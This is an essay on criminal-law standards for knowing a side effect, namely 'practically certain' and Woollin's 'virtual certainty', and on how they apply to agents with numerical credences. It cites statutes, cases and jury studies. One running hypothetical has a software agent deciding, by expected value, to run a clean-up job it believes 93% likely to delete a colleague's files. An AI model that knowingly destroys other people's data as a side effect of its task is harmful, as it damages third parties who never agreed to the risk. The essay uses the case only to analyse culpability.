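# When does a probabilistic agent know a side effect? Practical certainty, credence and behavioural tests

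## Knowing a side effect in law, and what a credence is

Criminal law grades wrongdoing partly by state of mind. Killing someone on purpose is usually a more serious offence than killing someone by taking a bad risk. A person who does not aim at a death but knows that it will follow falls between the two. The death is then a side effect, meaning a result of an action that is neither the agent's aim nor a means to it. In much of American law, a person knows a side effect when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. English courts use the similar phrase "virtual certainty". Neither phrase specifies a probability, and courts have managed without one because human defendants seldom think in numerical probabilities. The lack of a number is more awkward for an AI system, or any other agent, whose beliefs take the form of probabilities such as 0.93 or 0.997.

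### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

In the usual example, a person, D, places a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance money. D knows that the passengers are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes, but killing them is not D's purpose. The example comes from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales. Ashton (2021) applies it to machines in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*.

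Small changes to the story move D from one legal category to another. If D planted the bomb to kill a rival on board, the death would be D's purpose. The passengers' deaths would also be D's purpose if the insurance covered their lives, because D could then collect only if they died, and the law treats a chosen means as intended. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a defendant bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption, and the court found that the defendant had still intended to corrupt a public official. If the policy covers only the aircraft, the scheme would work just as well with no one on board. The deaths are then a side effect, and D's knowledge of them makes the conduct grave. If D expects the plane to fly empty but realises that a mechanic sometimes rides along, D is reckless, because D is knowingly risking a life.

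Probability plays a different role in each category. Purpose requires very little probability. In an example Ashton borrows, an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is unlikely still kills on purpose if the bullet strikes. Knowledge depends almost entirely on probability, because D does not aim at the passengers' deaths and D's only mental link to them is how sure D is that they will happen. Recklessness requires less certainty and adds a judgment about whether the risk was worth taking.

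The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many US states have adapted, defines these categories in section 2.02. A person causes a result purposely when causing it is their "conscious object". Under section 2.02(2)(b), a person causes a result knowingly when they are "aware that it is practically certain that his conduct will cause such a result". A person acts knowingly with respect to the nature of their conduct or its circumstances when they are "aware that his conduct is of that nature or that such circumstances exist".

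The limbs require awareness of different things. When someone sells a stolen bicycle, the fact that it is stolen is a circumstance, already true or false at the moment of sale, and the Code requires the seller to be aware of it (though a later subsection, 2.02(7), accepts awareness of a high probability). A death from a bomb is a result, and it still lies in the future when D acts. Nobody can be aware of a future event quite as they are aware of a present fact, which may be why the drafters asked for awareness that the event is practically certain. Degrees of belief therefore enter the definition of knowledge most directly through results, which include side effects.

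Under the same section, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person should have noticed such a risk but did not. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) proposes a similar rule for reckless manslaughter, under which the defendant must have been aware of a risk of death or serious injury, and taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances as the defendant knew or believed them to be. Both versions of recklessness depend on whether the reasons for taking the risk were good enough. A surgeon may therefore run a substantial risk of killing a patient without being reckless, if the likely benefit justifies the operation. The Code's definition of knowledge does not include this test. A surgeon who was practically certain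 that the patient would die would know it, however good the reasons for operating, and any justification would have to come from another part of the law.

### R v Woollin

English law reaches a similar result through intention. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious harm, and knowledge is not a separate basis for conviction. But if the defendant foresaw a side effect as virtually certain, the jury may treat it as intended. Lawyers call this oblique or indirect intention. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) gives the example of a person who pushes someone off a high cliff without intending, in the ordinary sense, to kill.

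The leading authority is *R v Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution charged the father with murder but accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The father argued that he had never thought about the consequences.

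The trial judge first told the jury that they could not infer an intention to do serious harm unless they were sure that such harm had been a virtual certainty and that the father had appreciated this. After an overnight adjournment, he told them that they could find the intention if the father must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted him of murder. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, holding that judges need to use the stricter phrase only when the defendant's actions and their consequences are the only evidence of intention.

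The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, held that the words "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. The court quashed the murder conviction and substituted one for manslaughter. It also confirmed that trial judges should use the direction from *R v Nedrick* (1986), in which the defendant poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. Under the *Woollin* version of that direction, jurors may not find the necessary intention unless they feel sure that the defendant's actions were virtually certain to kill or seriously injure someone, "barring some unforeseen intervention", and that the defendant "appreciated that such was the case".

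Lord Steyn wanted so strict a test partly because, in his account, *Hyam* had left the law in disarray. In that 1970s case, with facts much like those of *Nedrick*, three judges of the House upheld a murder conviction but gave three different standards: that death or serious harm was highly probable, that it was probable, and that there was a serious risk of it. He accepted that under the stricter test a murder charge may fail against a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team, because the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as a virtual certainty. He thought this tolerable because a jury could still convict of manslaughter, for which a judge may impose a life sentence.

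Either part of the direction can be met without the other. A baby thrown hard enough may be virtually certain to suffer serious harm while a man in a rage doesn't appreciate this, which was in effect the father's defence. Conversely, someone may feel completely sure that a powder will poison a guest when it is harmless to nearly everyone, and the guest may then die of a rare allergy to it. The death was not virtually certain in fact, even though the poisoner was sure of it. This example matters only where death was a side effect, since a poisoner who aimed to kill would be guilty anyway. In 2006 the Law Commission recommended a definition without the factual part, under which it would be enough that the defendant *thought* the result virtually certain. The government did not implement the Commission's recommendations on homicide offences. The American wording seems to keep a factual part,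 at least read literally, since a person can hardly be "aware" of a certainty that does not exist.

Two other features of the English rule affect what can be borrowed from it. First, even when both parts hold, jurors may find intention but need not. The Law Commission notes a 2003 decision in which the Court of Appeal held that a trial judge was wrong to tell a jury that it must find intention. Second, the jurors' certainty is separate from the defendant's. "Feel sure" is the standard of proof, while "virtual certainty" is what the defendant must have foreseen. If a jury were sure that a defendant foresaw a 60 per cent chance of death, the test would still not be met.

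The Law Commission is reviewing English homicide law again, and provisionally proposes dividing murder into a first degree, for killers who intended death, and a second degree, for those who intended serious injury. It expects to publish its final report in 2028 (*Law of homicide*, 2026). If the virtual certainty test survives such a reform, jurors may have to apply it separately to death and to serious injury, because a defendant can be virtually certain of causing serious injury but doubt that the victim will die.

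### An agent with a number

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent with credence 0 in a claim rules it out, and an agent with credence 1 has no doubt of it. Most people have credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads.

In a hypothetical case, a software agent has to free space on a shared server. It can run a clean-up job that empties an old folder where a colleague of the user may still keep files. The job would free enough space whether or not those files were in the folder, so deleting them is neither the agent's aim nor a means to it. The agent's credence that the job will delete the colleague's files is 0.93.

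Suppose the agent arrives at that figure as follows. It treats 100 possibilities as equally likely. In 6 of them the colleague has already moved the files. In the other 94 the files are still in the folder, but in one of these a permission setting protects them. That leaves 93 possibilities in which the job deletes them. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true, and the rule for finding it is to divide the probability of both by the probability of the thing supposed:

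P(deleted | still in folder) = P(deleted and still in folder) / P(still in folder) = 0.93 / 0.94 ≈ 0.989

An agent that looked in the folder and saw the files should therefore raise its credence from 0.93 to about 0.99. All these figures are also conditional on the agent running the job. If it doesn't run the job, its credence that the job will delete the files is 0.

To decide whether to run the job, the agent can compare *expected values*. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the free space is worth 10 points and losing the files subtracts 8. Running the job then has an expected value of 10 − (0.93 × 8) = 2.56 points, and doing nothing has an expected value of 0, so the agent runs the job. If losing the files subtracts 12 points instead, the expected value is 10 − (0.93 × 12) = −1.16, and the agent leaves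 the folder alone. The agent doesn't have to settle whether the files will be lost, and it would do the same calculation with a credence of 0.4 or 0.997.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The agent is well calibrated at 0.93 if the files disappear in about 930 of every 1,000 cases to which it gives that probability. If they disappear in only 700, the agent is overconfident. Calibration is measured over many judgments, so the outcome of a single case is almost no evidence about it. A well-calibrated agent can also be badly informed. An agent that had never looked in any folder might still be well calibrated if it gave every job the same probability, equal to the average rate of deletion.

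The agent does not aim to delete the colleague's files, but it is aware of a substantial risk of doing so, so recklessness fits fairly well if the job was not worth that risk. Knowledge is harder to establish. If the files were in fact in the folder, with nothing to protect them, their deletion was virtually certain, which satisfies the factual part of the *Woollin* direction. It is much less clear whether the agent appreciated this, because it gave the files a 7% chance of surviving. Some people would call a credence of 0.93 in deletion practical certainty, and others would say that it left the files a small but real chance. The legal tests divide agents into those who are practically certain and those who are not, but this agent has only a credence. At 0.997 the case for saying that it knew is stronger, but neither the Code nor *Woollin* indicates where between 0.93 and 0.997 the answer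 changes, or whether it changes there at all.

Ashton points out that algorithms lack legal personality and so cannot commit crimes. Developers still have reason to want systems that do not knowingly cause harm, and a prosecutor assessing the owner's role may want to establish what the algorithm foresaw. Ashton also expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than as a goal, which makes knowledge a more pressing category for them than purpose.

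The difficulty involves three questions that are easily confused. The first is how high the credence has to be. The answer might be a figure, or it might be that no figure is adequate and that knowing involves some other feature of the agent's state of mind.

We need to specify which probability we mean, because the agent has several. It assigns the side effect a probability of 0.93 for the job as planned, and 0.989 on the supposition that the files are still there. It would assign a different probability to somebody, somewhere, losing files if it ran the same job on every server in the company. The plane bomb case raises the same difficulty if the bomb is unreliable, since D is sure of the deaths only on the supposition that it explodes.

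In *R v Moloney*, a 1980s murder case that Ashton quotes, the trial judge reminded the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, so they had to judge his state of mind by what he did and said. Ashton argues that an investigator with access to an algorithm can look inside it, which makes a misjudged likelihood an observable fact, but this holds only if the system represents the likelihood somewhere. Ashton concedes that some systems, including those that learn by trial and error without building a model of their surroundings, may never explicitly predict the results of their actions. A language model will usually give a number if asked, but that may not be the number that guided what it did.

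## How much certainty the law and ordinary speakers require

The Model Penal Code sets no numerical threshold for "practically certain". Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), asked whether the phrase means close to 100 per cent or whether, for example, 80 per cent would do. The software agent has a credence of 0.93 that a clean-up job will delete a colleague's files. It knows that the job will delete them if 80 per cent is enough, but probably doesn't if the threshold is close to 100 per cent. Simons thought that a revised Code should be clearer on the point, even if its drafters were uncomfortable with a precise figure.

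### Why codes and courts avoid a figure

Legislatures and courts have defined the required certainty in words, partly because the evidence in most trials could not support a number. Jurors rarely learn how likely a defendant thought a result was, and the defendant may never have considered it as a probability. Jurors have to infer a state of mind from what the defendant did, said and had reason to expect. If the threshold were 95 per cent, they would have to distinguish a defendant who was 94 per cent sure from one who was 96 per cent sure, which ordinary evidence would not let them do. The clearest cases don't require that precision, because anyone who sets off a reliable bomb on a full aircraft is practically certain of killing people by any plausible threshold.

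Jurors may also find percentages hard to use, so Simons suggests giving them an equivalent paraphrase alongside any number. Macleod raises the same worry in *Belief States in Criminal Law* (2016), which compares legal definitions with ordinary people's use of the same words.

Many American federal crimes require knowledge, but the statutes usually don't define it, and some courts don't either. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states, regards the word's meaning as "a matter of common knowledge", so jurors there tend to get no definition. Macleod also cites a 1980 Senate report that found five different meanings of "knowledge" in federal appeal decisions.

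The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* describes knowledge of a result as awareness that it "will almost certainly obtain". It adds that nobody can define precisely which risks the law forbids a person to ignore. That remark concerns recklessness, which depends partly on whether a risk was worth taking, and no single percentage could settle that question. Knowledge involves no such judgment, so the same objection does not rule out a numerical threshold for it.

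### What commentators agree on

Macleod finds that legal commentators partly agree on how much certainty is required. They hold that the level is the same in every case and that it is above 50 per cent, probably a good deal higher.

Simons calls knowledge an "invariant" mental state, meaning that a person either has the required certainty or lacks it, whatever else is true of the situation. Suppose one person is 93 per cent sure that a job will delete some files, and another is 93 per cent sure that an explosion will kill a guard. On the invariant view, either both know what they will cause or neither does. The death is far worse than the loss of the files, but that affects which crime has been committed and how severe the sentence should be. It has no bearing on how sure each person was. (Some philosophers disagree even about ordinary belief, and hold that whether someone believes a thing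 can depend on what is at stake.)

The main reason for invariance is that the Code's categories have different roles. Recklessness already includes a judgment about whether the risk was justified. Commentators want knowledge to be purely descriptive, so that a jury that finds it is only stating a fact about the defendant's mind. If the required certainty fell as the harm became worse, the jury would also be judging how bad the conduct was, and could count the severity of the harm against the defendant twice.

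The minimum of 50 per cent comes from an argument about belief. People who know something also believe it, and people who believe something think it more likely to be true than false. An agent with a credence of 0.4 that the files will be lost expects them to survive, so it would be strange to say it knows they will be lost. The argument doesn't show that a credence of 0.51 is enough for knowledge.

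Ordinary usage and legal commentary also support a higher threshold. People do not normally claim to know something unless they feel fairly sure of it. In a leading treatise, LaFave and Scott write of "almost-certainty", and Ira Robbins goes further, holding that criminal knowledge excludes all doubt. On Robbins's view, no credence below 1 would be enough, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's choice of "practically certain" over "certain".

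The other argument is that knowledge has to stay distinct from recklessness. A reckless person is aware of a "substantial" risk, which can be much less than an even chance. Simons uses 5 per cent as an illustration, and quotes a Colorado Supreme Court decision that a one-in-six chance of death, as in Russian roulette, is substantial. If knowledge began just above 50 per cent, it would cover a driver who thought a fatal crash slightly more likely than not, as well as the man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance. In Colorado, according to Macleod, a knowing homicide carried a mandatory sentence of 16 to 48 years, while a reckless one carried two to six years and no mandatory term. Since the sentences are at least ten years apart, the two states of mind should differ markedly.

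That is a good argument for a high threshold, but it gives little help in deciding where to set it. Thresholds of 80 and 99 per cent would both leave plenty of room for recklessness below them. The drafters of the Model Penal Code left only a hint. Their commentary describes Ohio's rule, under which a result need only be "probable", as "more expansive" than their own, so they evidently meant something well above an even chance.

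### The wording of the codes

Some American states that adapted the Model Penal Code changed its language. Some also require different degrees of certainty for results and for circumstances. The table gives the main variants and a proposal for the District of Columbia.

| Code | Result | Circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | "practically certain" | aware that it exists; a "high probability" is enough unless the person believes otherwise |
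| District of Columbia (proposed) | "practically certain" | "practically certain" |
| Illinois | "practically certain" | aware that it exists, which includes a "substantial probability" |
| Texas | "reasonably certain" | aware that it exists |
| Montana | "highly probable" | aware that it exists; a "high probability" is enough |
| Ohio | "probably" | "probably" |

A credence of 0.93 is clearly enough in Ohio, where Simons takes "probably" to mean more likely than not. That is the closest any of these codes comes to a numerical threshold. A credence of 0.93 would very likely satisfy Montana's "highly probable" as well. Texas's "reasonably certain" is harder to apply because it may be a little weaker than "practically certain" or mean much the same. Reasonable people could disagree about whether 0.93 meets the Model Penal Code's own wording. Taken literally, these codes could treat the same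 agent as knowing in one state and at most reckless in another.

A few states define knowledge without referring to degrees of probability. In North Dakota, according to a 2004 memorandum prepared for the state's legislature, a person acts knowingly if they know or have "a firm belief, unaccompanied by substantial doubt" that they are doing the thing in question. In Wisconsin, knowing a fact requires only believing that it exists. These definitions are closer to *outright belief*, which means simply believing something rather than holding some credence in it. They are still hard to apply to an agent with a credence of 0.93, because someone has to decide whether a 7 per cent chance of error is a "substantial doubt", or whether the agent believes the claim at all.

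Washington's definition also differs from the others because, as Simons points out, it covers people with information that would lead a reasonable person to believe the fact. That sounds more like negligence than knowledge. The state's supreme court has narrowed the definition since 1980, holding that jurors may, but need not, infer actual knowledge from such information.

The fullest recent attempt to tidy up these definitions is the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report No. 2* (2017). The drafters observed that the Model Penal Code's commentary accepts that knowledge of a circumstance will often fall short of absolute certainty, but does not say how far short. They also doubted that the Code's requirements were consistent. Section 2.02(7) accepts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge of a fact, and this weaker requirement seems to override the requirement that the person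 be aware that the circumstance exists. The drafters wondered what difference then remained between a high probability and a practical certainty, and whether a code should distinguish them.

The distinction can be awkward to apply, as the clean-up agent shows. The agent has a credence of 0.94 that the colleague's files are still in the folder, which is a belief about a circumstance, and a credence of 0.93 that the job will delete them, which is a belief about a result. If 0.94 counts as a high probability but 0.93 falls short of practical certainty, the agent knows that the files are there but does not know that it will delete them. The two credences differ by only one percentage point, because there is a small chance that a permission setting protects the files.

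The Commission's solution was to require practical certainty for both. Its example of a knowing killer is a campaigner against child labour who blows up a factory. The campaigner would prefer not to hurt the night guard but is practically certain that the guard will die. The example explains the idea well but doesn't show how certain a person must be, since the campaigner's certainty would meet almost any threshold.

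The Commission also separated the degree of certainty from the accuracy of the belief. It proposed a parallel category, "intent", for a person who *believes* that a result is practically certain, and kept "knowledge" for a person who is *aware* of it. The drafters meant "intent" for crimes such as attempted murder, in which the result may never happen, because they thought it misleading to say someone knew that a death would follow when nobody died. A threshold for credence can settle how sure the person must be, but not whether the belief must also be correct.

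The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report #35* (2020) kept practical certainty as the standard for knowledge of both results and circumstances. The wording never became law because Congress rejected the District's new code. The Heritage Foundation's *The D.C. City Council Failed at Criminal Justice Reform* recounts that rejection with approval.

International criminal law uses a similar standard, also without a numerical threshold. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The same phrase defines knowledge of a consequence. In *Bemba* in 2009, the Court's pre-trial judges read this phrase as requiring virtual or practical certainty and held that recklessness was not enough. The Appeals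 Chamber adopted the virtual certainty standard in *Lubanga* in 2014.

### Numbers from outside criminal law

People in other fields have attached figures to similar phrases. In *Ars Conjectandi*, published posthumously in 1713, the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli called a thing "morally certain" if its probability was so close to full certainty that nobody could perceive the difference, and gave 999/1000 as an example. He recommended that the authorities set a figure for judges to follow, such as 99/100 or 999/1000, to keep them from favouring one side.

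The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a scale of terms for how probable an outcome is judged to be. "Virtually certain" means a judged probability of 99 to 100 per cent, "very likely" means 90 to 100 per cent, and "likely" means 66 to 100 per cent.

The choice between these figures would make a large difference to the agents discussed so far:

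| Possible minimum for knowledge | Credence of 0.93 | Credence of 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 (Ohio, as Simons reads it) | knows | knows |
| 0.8 (the lower figure in Simons's question) | knows | knows |
| 0.99 (the IPCC's "virtually certain") | does not know | knows |
| 0.999 (Bernoulli's example) | does not know | does not know |

Neither outside figure can simply be carried over. Bernoulli was writing about how sure a judge should be before treating something as established, which concerns the standard of proof, not how sure the defendant was. He offered 999/1000 as an illustration, with 99/100 as a possible alternative, and did not derive either from an account of blame.

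The IPCC's 99 per cent threshold for "virtually certain" is weak evidence of what English judges mean by "virtual certainty", despite the closer wording. The panel adopted its scale so that hundreds of scientists would write consistently about uncertain findings, and it had no reason to consider how sure a person must be of causing a death before the law treats them almost as though they had wanted it. When Lord Steyn endorsed "virtual certainty" in *R v Woollin*, he was separating murder from manslaughter, and nothing suggests that he had 99 per cent in mind.

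The panel's experience shows that an institution can stipulate a meaning for such a phrase and use it for years. But David Budescu and colleagues have found that lay readers tend to understand the panel's terms as less extreme than the panel intends, and jurors might do the same. A court that adopted a numerical meaning would therefore have to tell jurors the number.

### Telling knowledge from recklessness

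If jurors could reliably tell knowing conduct from reckless conduct, the law could do without a numerical threshold. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues tested whether they can. They gave adults eligible for jury service short descriptions of people who caused harm and asked them to match each one to a Model Penal Code category. The descriptions stated each person's state of mind directly, in language similar to the Code's, so participants did not have to infer it from evidence. Participants also had the Code's definitions in front of them.

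Macleod reports that participants did well with the categories at the two ends, correctly labelling 78 per cent of the purposeful cases and 88 per cent of the blameless ones. They correctly labelled only half of the knowing cases and called 30 per cent of them reckless. They correctly labelled 40 per cent of the reckless cases and called 42 per cent of them knowing.

The wording of the descriptions explains some of the confusion. In *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Matthew Ginther and colleagues described the reckless characters' beliefs with weaker phrases, such as "some risk" instead of "very likely", and participants improved. Even in the best version, participants recognised the reckless cases only 59 per cent of the time. In about 70 per cent of their mistakes, they called the cases knowing. These mistakes made up roughly 29 per cent of all answers, down from 42 per cent in the earlier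 study.

The researchers in these experiments had to decide in advance which descriptions showed knowledge, so that they could mark answers right or wrong. But if "practically certain" might mean as little as 80 per cent, a participant who answers "knowing" for a character who thinks a harm is "very likely" has not clearly made a mistake. Some of the measured error may therefore come from a boundary that the Code leaves vague. Ginther's results support this, because participants became more accurate once the reckless cases were further from the boundary. The vague boundary doesn't explain all of the error, however, since many people still chose "knowing" for a character who was aware only of some risk.

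Participants in such studies also answer alone. A real jury hears arguments from both sides and discusses the case, which might correct some errors but reinforce others.

For *Predicting the Knowledge–Recklessness Distinction in the Human Brain* (2017), Iris Vilares and colleagues scanned the brains of 40 people as they decided whether to carry a hypothetical suitcase through a security checkpoint. The researchers varied the probability that the suitcase held contraband. They treated trials in which participants were sure that it did as cases of knowledge, and trials in which there was only a risk as cases of recklessness. A machine-learning program could predict from the scans with high accuracy which situation a participant was in, although its success depended on the size of the risks and on how much information the participants had about them.

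This suggests that the difference between certainty and risk is real for the person making the decision, even if observers struggle to apply the legal labels. But the experiment doesn't show where the boundary lies, because the knowing participants were *certain* about the contraband, and it compared full certainty with various degrees of doubt. Someone who was 99.7 per cent sure would count as reckless in that comparison, though most lawyers would probably say they knew.

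### Good and bad side effects

Another group of experiments suggests that people ascribe knowledge more readily when a side effect is bad. They are based on a story that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants only to make money. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. A second version of the story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

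Knobe asked whether the chairman had brought about the side effect intentionally. Among those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said he had, while 77 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had not. In *The Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* (2010), James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter used the same story but asked whether the chairman *knew* that the programme would harm (or help) the environment. In the harmful case, readers were significantly more likely to say that he knew, although the vice-president had given him the same assurance in both cases. Later experiments with other stories found the same pattern.

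One explanation is that people want to blame the chairman, so they attribute to him whatever state of mind would justify the blame. Macleod thinks this can be only part of the explanation. The effect also appears when someone breaks a morally neutral convention, or even does something admirable against their own interests, where there is less to blame.

Another explanation is that readers think the chairman formed a firmer belief about the harm than he would have formed about a benefit. Breaking a norm can bring penalties or criticism, so people assume that anyone about to break one will have considered it first. On this account, readers could be applying the same standard of knowledge in both cases. The original story cannot separate these explanations, because it does not specify the chairman's degree of belief.

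The standard looks more flexible in a variation on the story, where the chairman hears of either a "slight chance" of harm or a "very strong chance" of benefit. Macleod reports that readers were still more willing to ascribe knowledge in the harmful case. Taken at face value, a slight chance falls below any threshold that a commentator has proposed. Some readers may have meant only that the chairman knew there was *a risk* of harm, which would be true. That reading is plausible but untested in these results, and it would matter a great deal in court, because knowing that there is a risk is recklessness.

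Time pressure, like bad outcomes, can affect whether people say that someone knows something. In an experiment by Joseph Shin (2014), a medical student has to choose one of three drugs for a patient during a staff shortage, and picks the right one. Participants were more likely to say that the student knew it was the right drug when she had two minutes to decide than when she had several months. Someone with months to investigate has at least as much opportunity to become sure, so a standard based only on certainty would not predict this result. The result fits Macleod's proposal that people ascribe knowledge when someone has a true belief and ought, in the circumstances, to act as though the matter were settled. The student should keep checking if she has months to decide, but she has no time to do so if she has only two minutes.

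If jurors think this way, the phrase "practically certain" may encourage them to. Lawyers usually take "practically" to mean "almost", but a juror could take it to mean "for practical purposes" and so ask whether the defendant was sure enough that a decent person would have acted differently. Macleod finds no sign in the Code's history that its drafters intended this second meaning. Many jury instructions also present "practically certain" and "high probability" as alternative ways of showing knowledge, which gives jurors a further reason to settle for high probability.

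### Whether jurors or the threshold are at fault

Macleod concludes that jurors ascribe knowledge in more cases than legal scholars would accept, and that knowledge and recklessness barely differ in practice. The first claim is well supported. Jurors in the sorting studies often chose "knowing" for people who were aware only of a risk, and the chairman experiments also support the claim for harmful side effects, which criminal trials usually concern.

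The second claim is too strong. Participants in the first sorting study could hardly separate the categories, but they did better once the descriptions were clearer. This suggests that the distinction is hard to draw but doesn't disappear, and that instructions can make it easier.

The two findings undermine the assumption that a legislature can write "knowingly" into a statute and rely on ordinary speakers to supply a fixed degree of certainty. Ordinary usage seems to be more flexible, and may depend on how bad the outcome is and whether the person could have checked, as well as on how sure they were. Neither finding shows that an invariant threshold is the wrong standard. Commentators who defend one are describing what the law should count as knowledge, and people's failure to apply a rule that nobody has stated to them is poor evidence against it.

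Studies of language cannot settle whether the law should follow ordinary usage and require less certainty when the harm is worse. Macleod warns against moving too quickly from how people use a word to how courts should punish. Even if "know" is flexible in this way in everyday English, a legislature might have good reasons to define a stricter concept for criminal trials, such as consistency between cases or fair warning to defendants. It might also have reasons to abandon the distinction between knowledge and recklessness.

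If the distinction is worth keeping, Macleod suggests telling jurors how sure a defendant must have been, "say, 90%". A fixed threshold like this is the main remedy proposed for jurors' flexibility. It would stop jurors from openly lowering the standard when the harm was serious, but they might still overestimate how sure the defendant had been. That error should be smaller where the agent's credence is on record. An experiment could test this by telling every participant that an agent was 93 per cent sure of a side effect and varying only how harmful the side effect was.

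The 90 per cent threshold is only an example. The clean-up agent's credence of 0.93 would count as knowledge at that threshold but not at 99 per cent, and Macleod gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Justifying a choice would require explaining why being nearly sure of a harm is worse than knowingly risking it, and how much doubt is enough to make a difference.

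## Which probability has to be high: one act, a successful act, or many acts

A legislature could set the knowledge threshold at 0.99 and still leave many cases undecided until someone chose which of the agent's credences to compare with it. An agent can hold very different credences about what looks like the same harm. Suppose D hides an unreliable bomb on an aircraft to get the insurance money. D may think it unlikely that the passengers will die, yet be certain that they will die if the bomb explodes. If D does this every week, D may also be nearly sure that some passengers will die eventually.

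### Ashton's two-part definition

Under Ashton's (2021) definition in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if either of two probabilities is high enough. Oblique intent is the category in English law closest to knowledge in the Model Penal Code, so the definition can also serve as a test for knowing a side effect.

The definition needs a prior account of what the agent intends. One account Ashton uses is a counterfactual test that Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed in 2015. Roughly, you make an outcome impossible and see whether the agent's best plan changes. Suppose the bomb is reliable, and D values the insurance money at 100 points, the passengers' deaths at −20 and a shopping trip, the only alternative, at 1. Planting the bomb is worth 80 points, so D plants it. If the insurer could never pay, planting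 would be worth −20 and D would go shopping, so D intends the payout. If the passengers could not die, planting would be worth 100 and D would still do it, so the deaths are a side effect.

Let *a* be the action, *y* the outcome the agent intends, *x* the side effect, and C a confidence level somewhere between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends *x* if at least one of these holds:

P(x | a) > C

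P(x | a, y) = P(x and y | a) / P(y | a) > C

The top line uses the probability of the side effect given that the agent acts. The other line uses the *success-conditional probability*, which is the probability of the side effect given that the agent acts and achieves its aim. C is the knowledge threshold, and Ashton does not give it a value.

Ashton's full notation shows where these probabilities come from. The plain probability is a sum over possible situations:

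P(x | a) = Σ P(M, u) × 1[x occurs in (M, u) if the agent does a]

M is a model of what causes what, and u specifies how every matter of chance turns out, such as whether the detonator works. P(M, u) is the agent's probability for that combination. The term in square brackets is 1 if the side effect would follow from the action in that situation and 0 if it wouldn't, and Σ means adding up the results. The success-conditional probability is the total probability of the situations in which the action produces both the side effect and the aim, divided by the total probability of those in which it produces the aim.

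In Ashton's main example, the bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of detonating. If it does, the insurer will certainly pay and everyone on board will certainly die. The plain probability of death is 0.015, far below any plausible threshold. The probability of a payout is also 0.015, as is the probability of both death and a payout. The success-conditional probability, which is the probability of death given a payout, is therefore 0.015 / 0.015 = 1, so D obliquely intends the deaths whatever the value of C. A better detonator would raise the plain probability but leave the success-conditional one at 1.

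The relevant probabilities are the agent's own at the time of acting. In Ashton's companion paper, D's state of mind is the same if the bomb turns out to be a dud or a fake sold by undercover police, because D did not know that when planting it. The fake could never explode, so on the true facts success has probability zero and the probability of the side effect given success is undefined. D still gives the explosion some chance, so D's own conditional probability is defined. The test is purely subjective, unlike the *Woollin* direction, which also requires that death or serious harm was in fact a virtual certainty.

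For the software agent with the clean-up job, the plain probability of deleting the colleague's files and the success-conditional probability are both 0.93. The job is sure to free the space, so supposing that it succeeds adds no information. If the job crashed half the time before deleting anything, the plain probability would fall to 0.465 and the success-conditional probability would stay at 0.93. Supposing instead that the files are still in the folder gives 0.989. Ashton's definition allows the supposition that the agent gets what it wants, but the presence of the files is not something this agent wants.

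### Supposing that the plan succeeds

The success-conditional part follows a proposal for English law. Under a Home Office draft bill that the Law Commission reprinted in 2015, a person who knew that a side effect would ordinarily occur "if he were to succeed in his purpose" would intend that side effect. Ashton also finds this wording in a Law Commission document of 1993, five years before *Woollin*.

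Ashton explains that the proposal treats side effects consistently with aims. A person who shoots to kill intends the death even when a hit is very unlikely. If D intends the payout despite having only a slim chance of collecting it, it would be odd for that same slim chance to excuse D for deaths that are bound to accompany the payout.

The *Woollin* direction doesn't clearly support this result. It makes an exception for an "unforeseen intervention", which would cover a passenger who unexpectedly finds the bomb and disarms it, but D foresees that the detonator will probably fail. The Model Penal Code supports the result even less, because its "practically certain" standard doesn't include an assumption that the plan works. Read literally, it would not treat the unreliable bomber as knowingly killing anyone. The bomber could still face a heavy sentence, since the Code also classes a reckless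 killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life.

The success clause gives odder results when an aim almost never succeeds. Suppose an amateur tries to put a home-made rocket into orbit and thinks the chance of success is one in a million. If the rocket reached orbit, it would certainly drop a spent stage on a neighbour's greenhouse. If it failed, it would fall harmlessly in the amateur's own field. A second amateur flies a smaller rocket that is certain to reach its planned height but has an even chance of coming down on the same greenhouse. With C at 0.99, the first amateur obliquely intends to break the greenhouse and the second does not, although the second is 500,000 times more likely to break it.

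This view has some merit, because the first amateur is trying to bring about a situation that is certain to include a broken greenhouse, and has in effect accepted the damage as part of success. The second amateur can sincerely hope for a launch that achieves everything and breaks nothing. But accepting damage is different from expecting it. The first amateur is almost sure that the greenhouse won't be broken, so nobody would say that the amateur *knows* it will be. The amateur does know that it *would* be broken if the launch succeeded.

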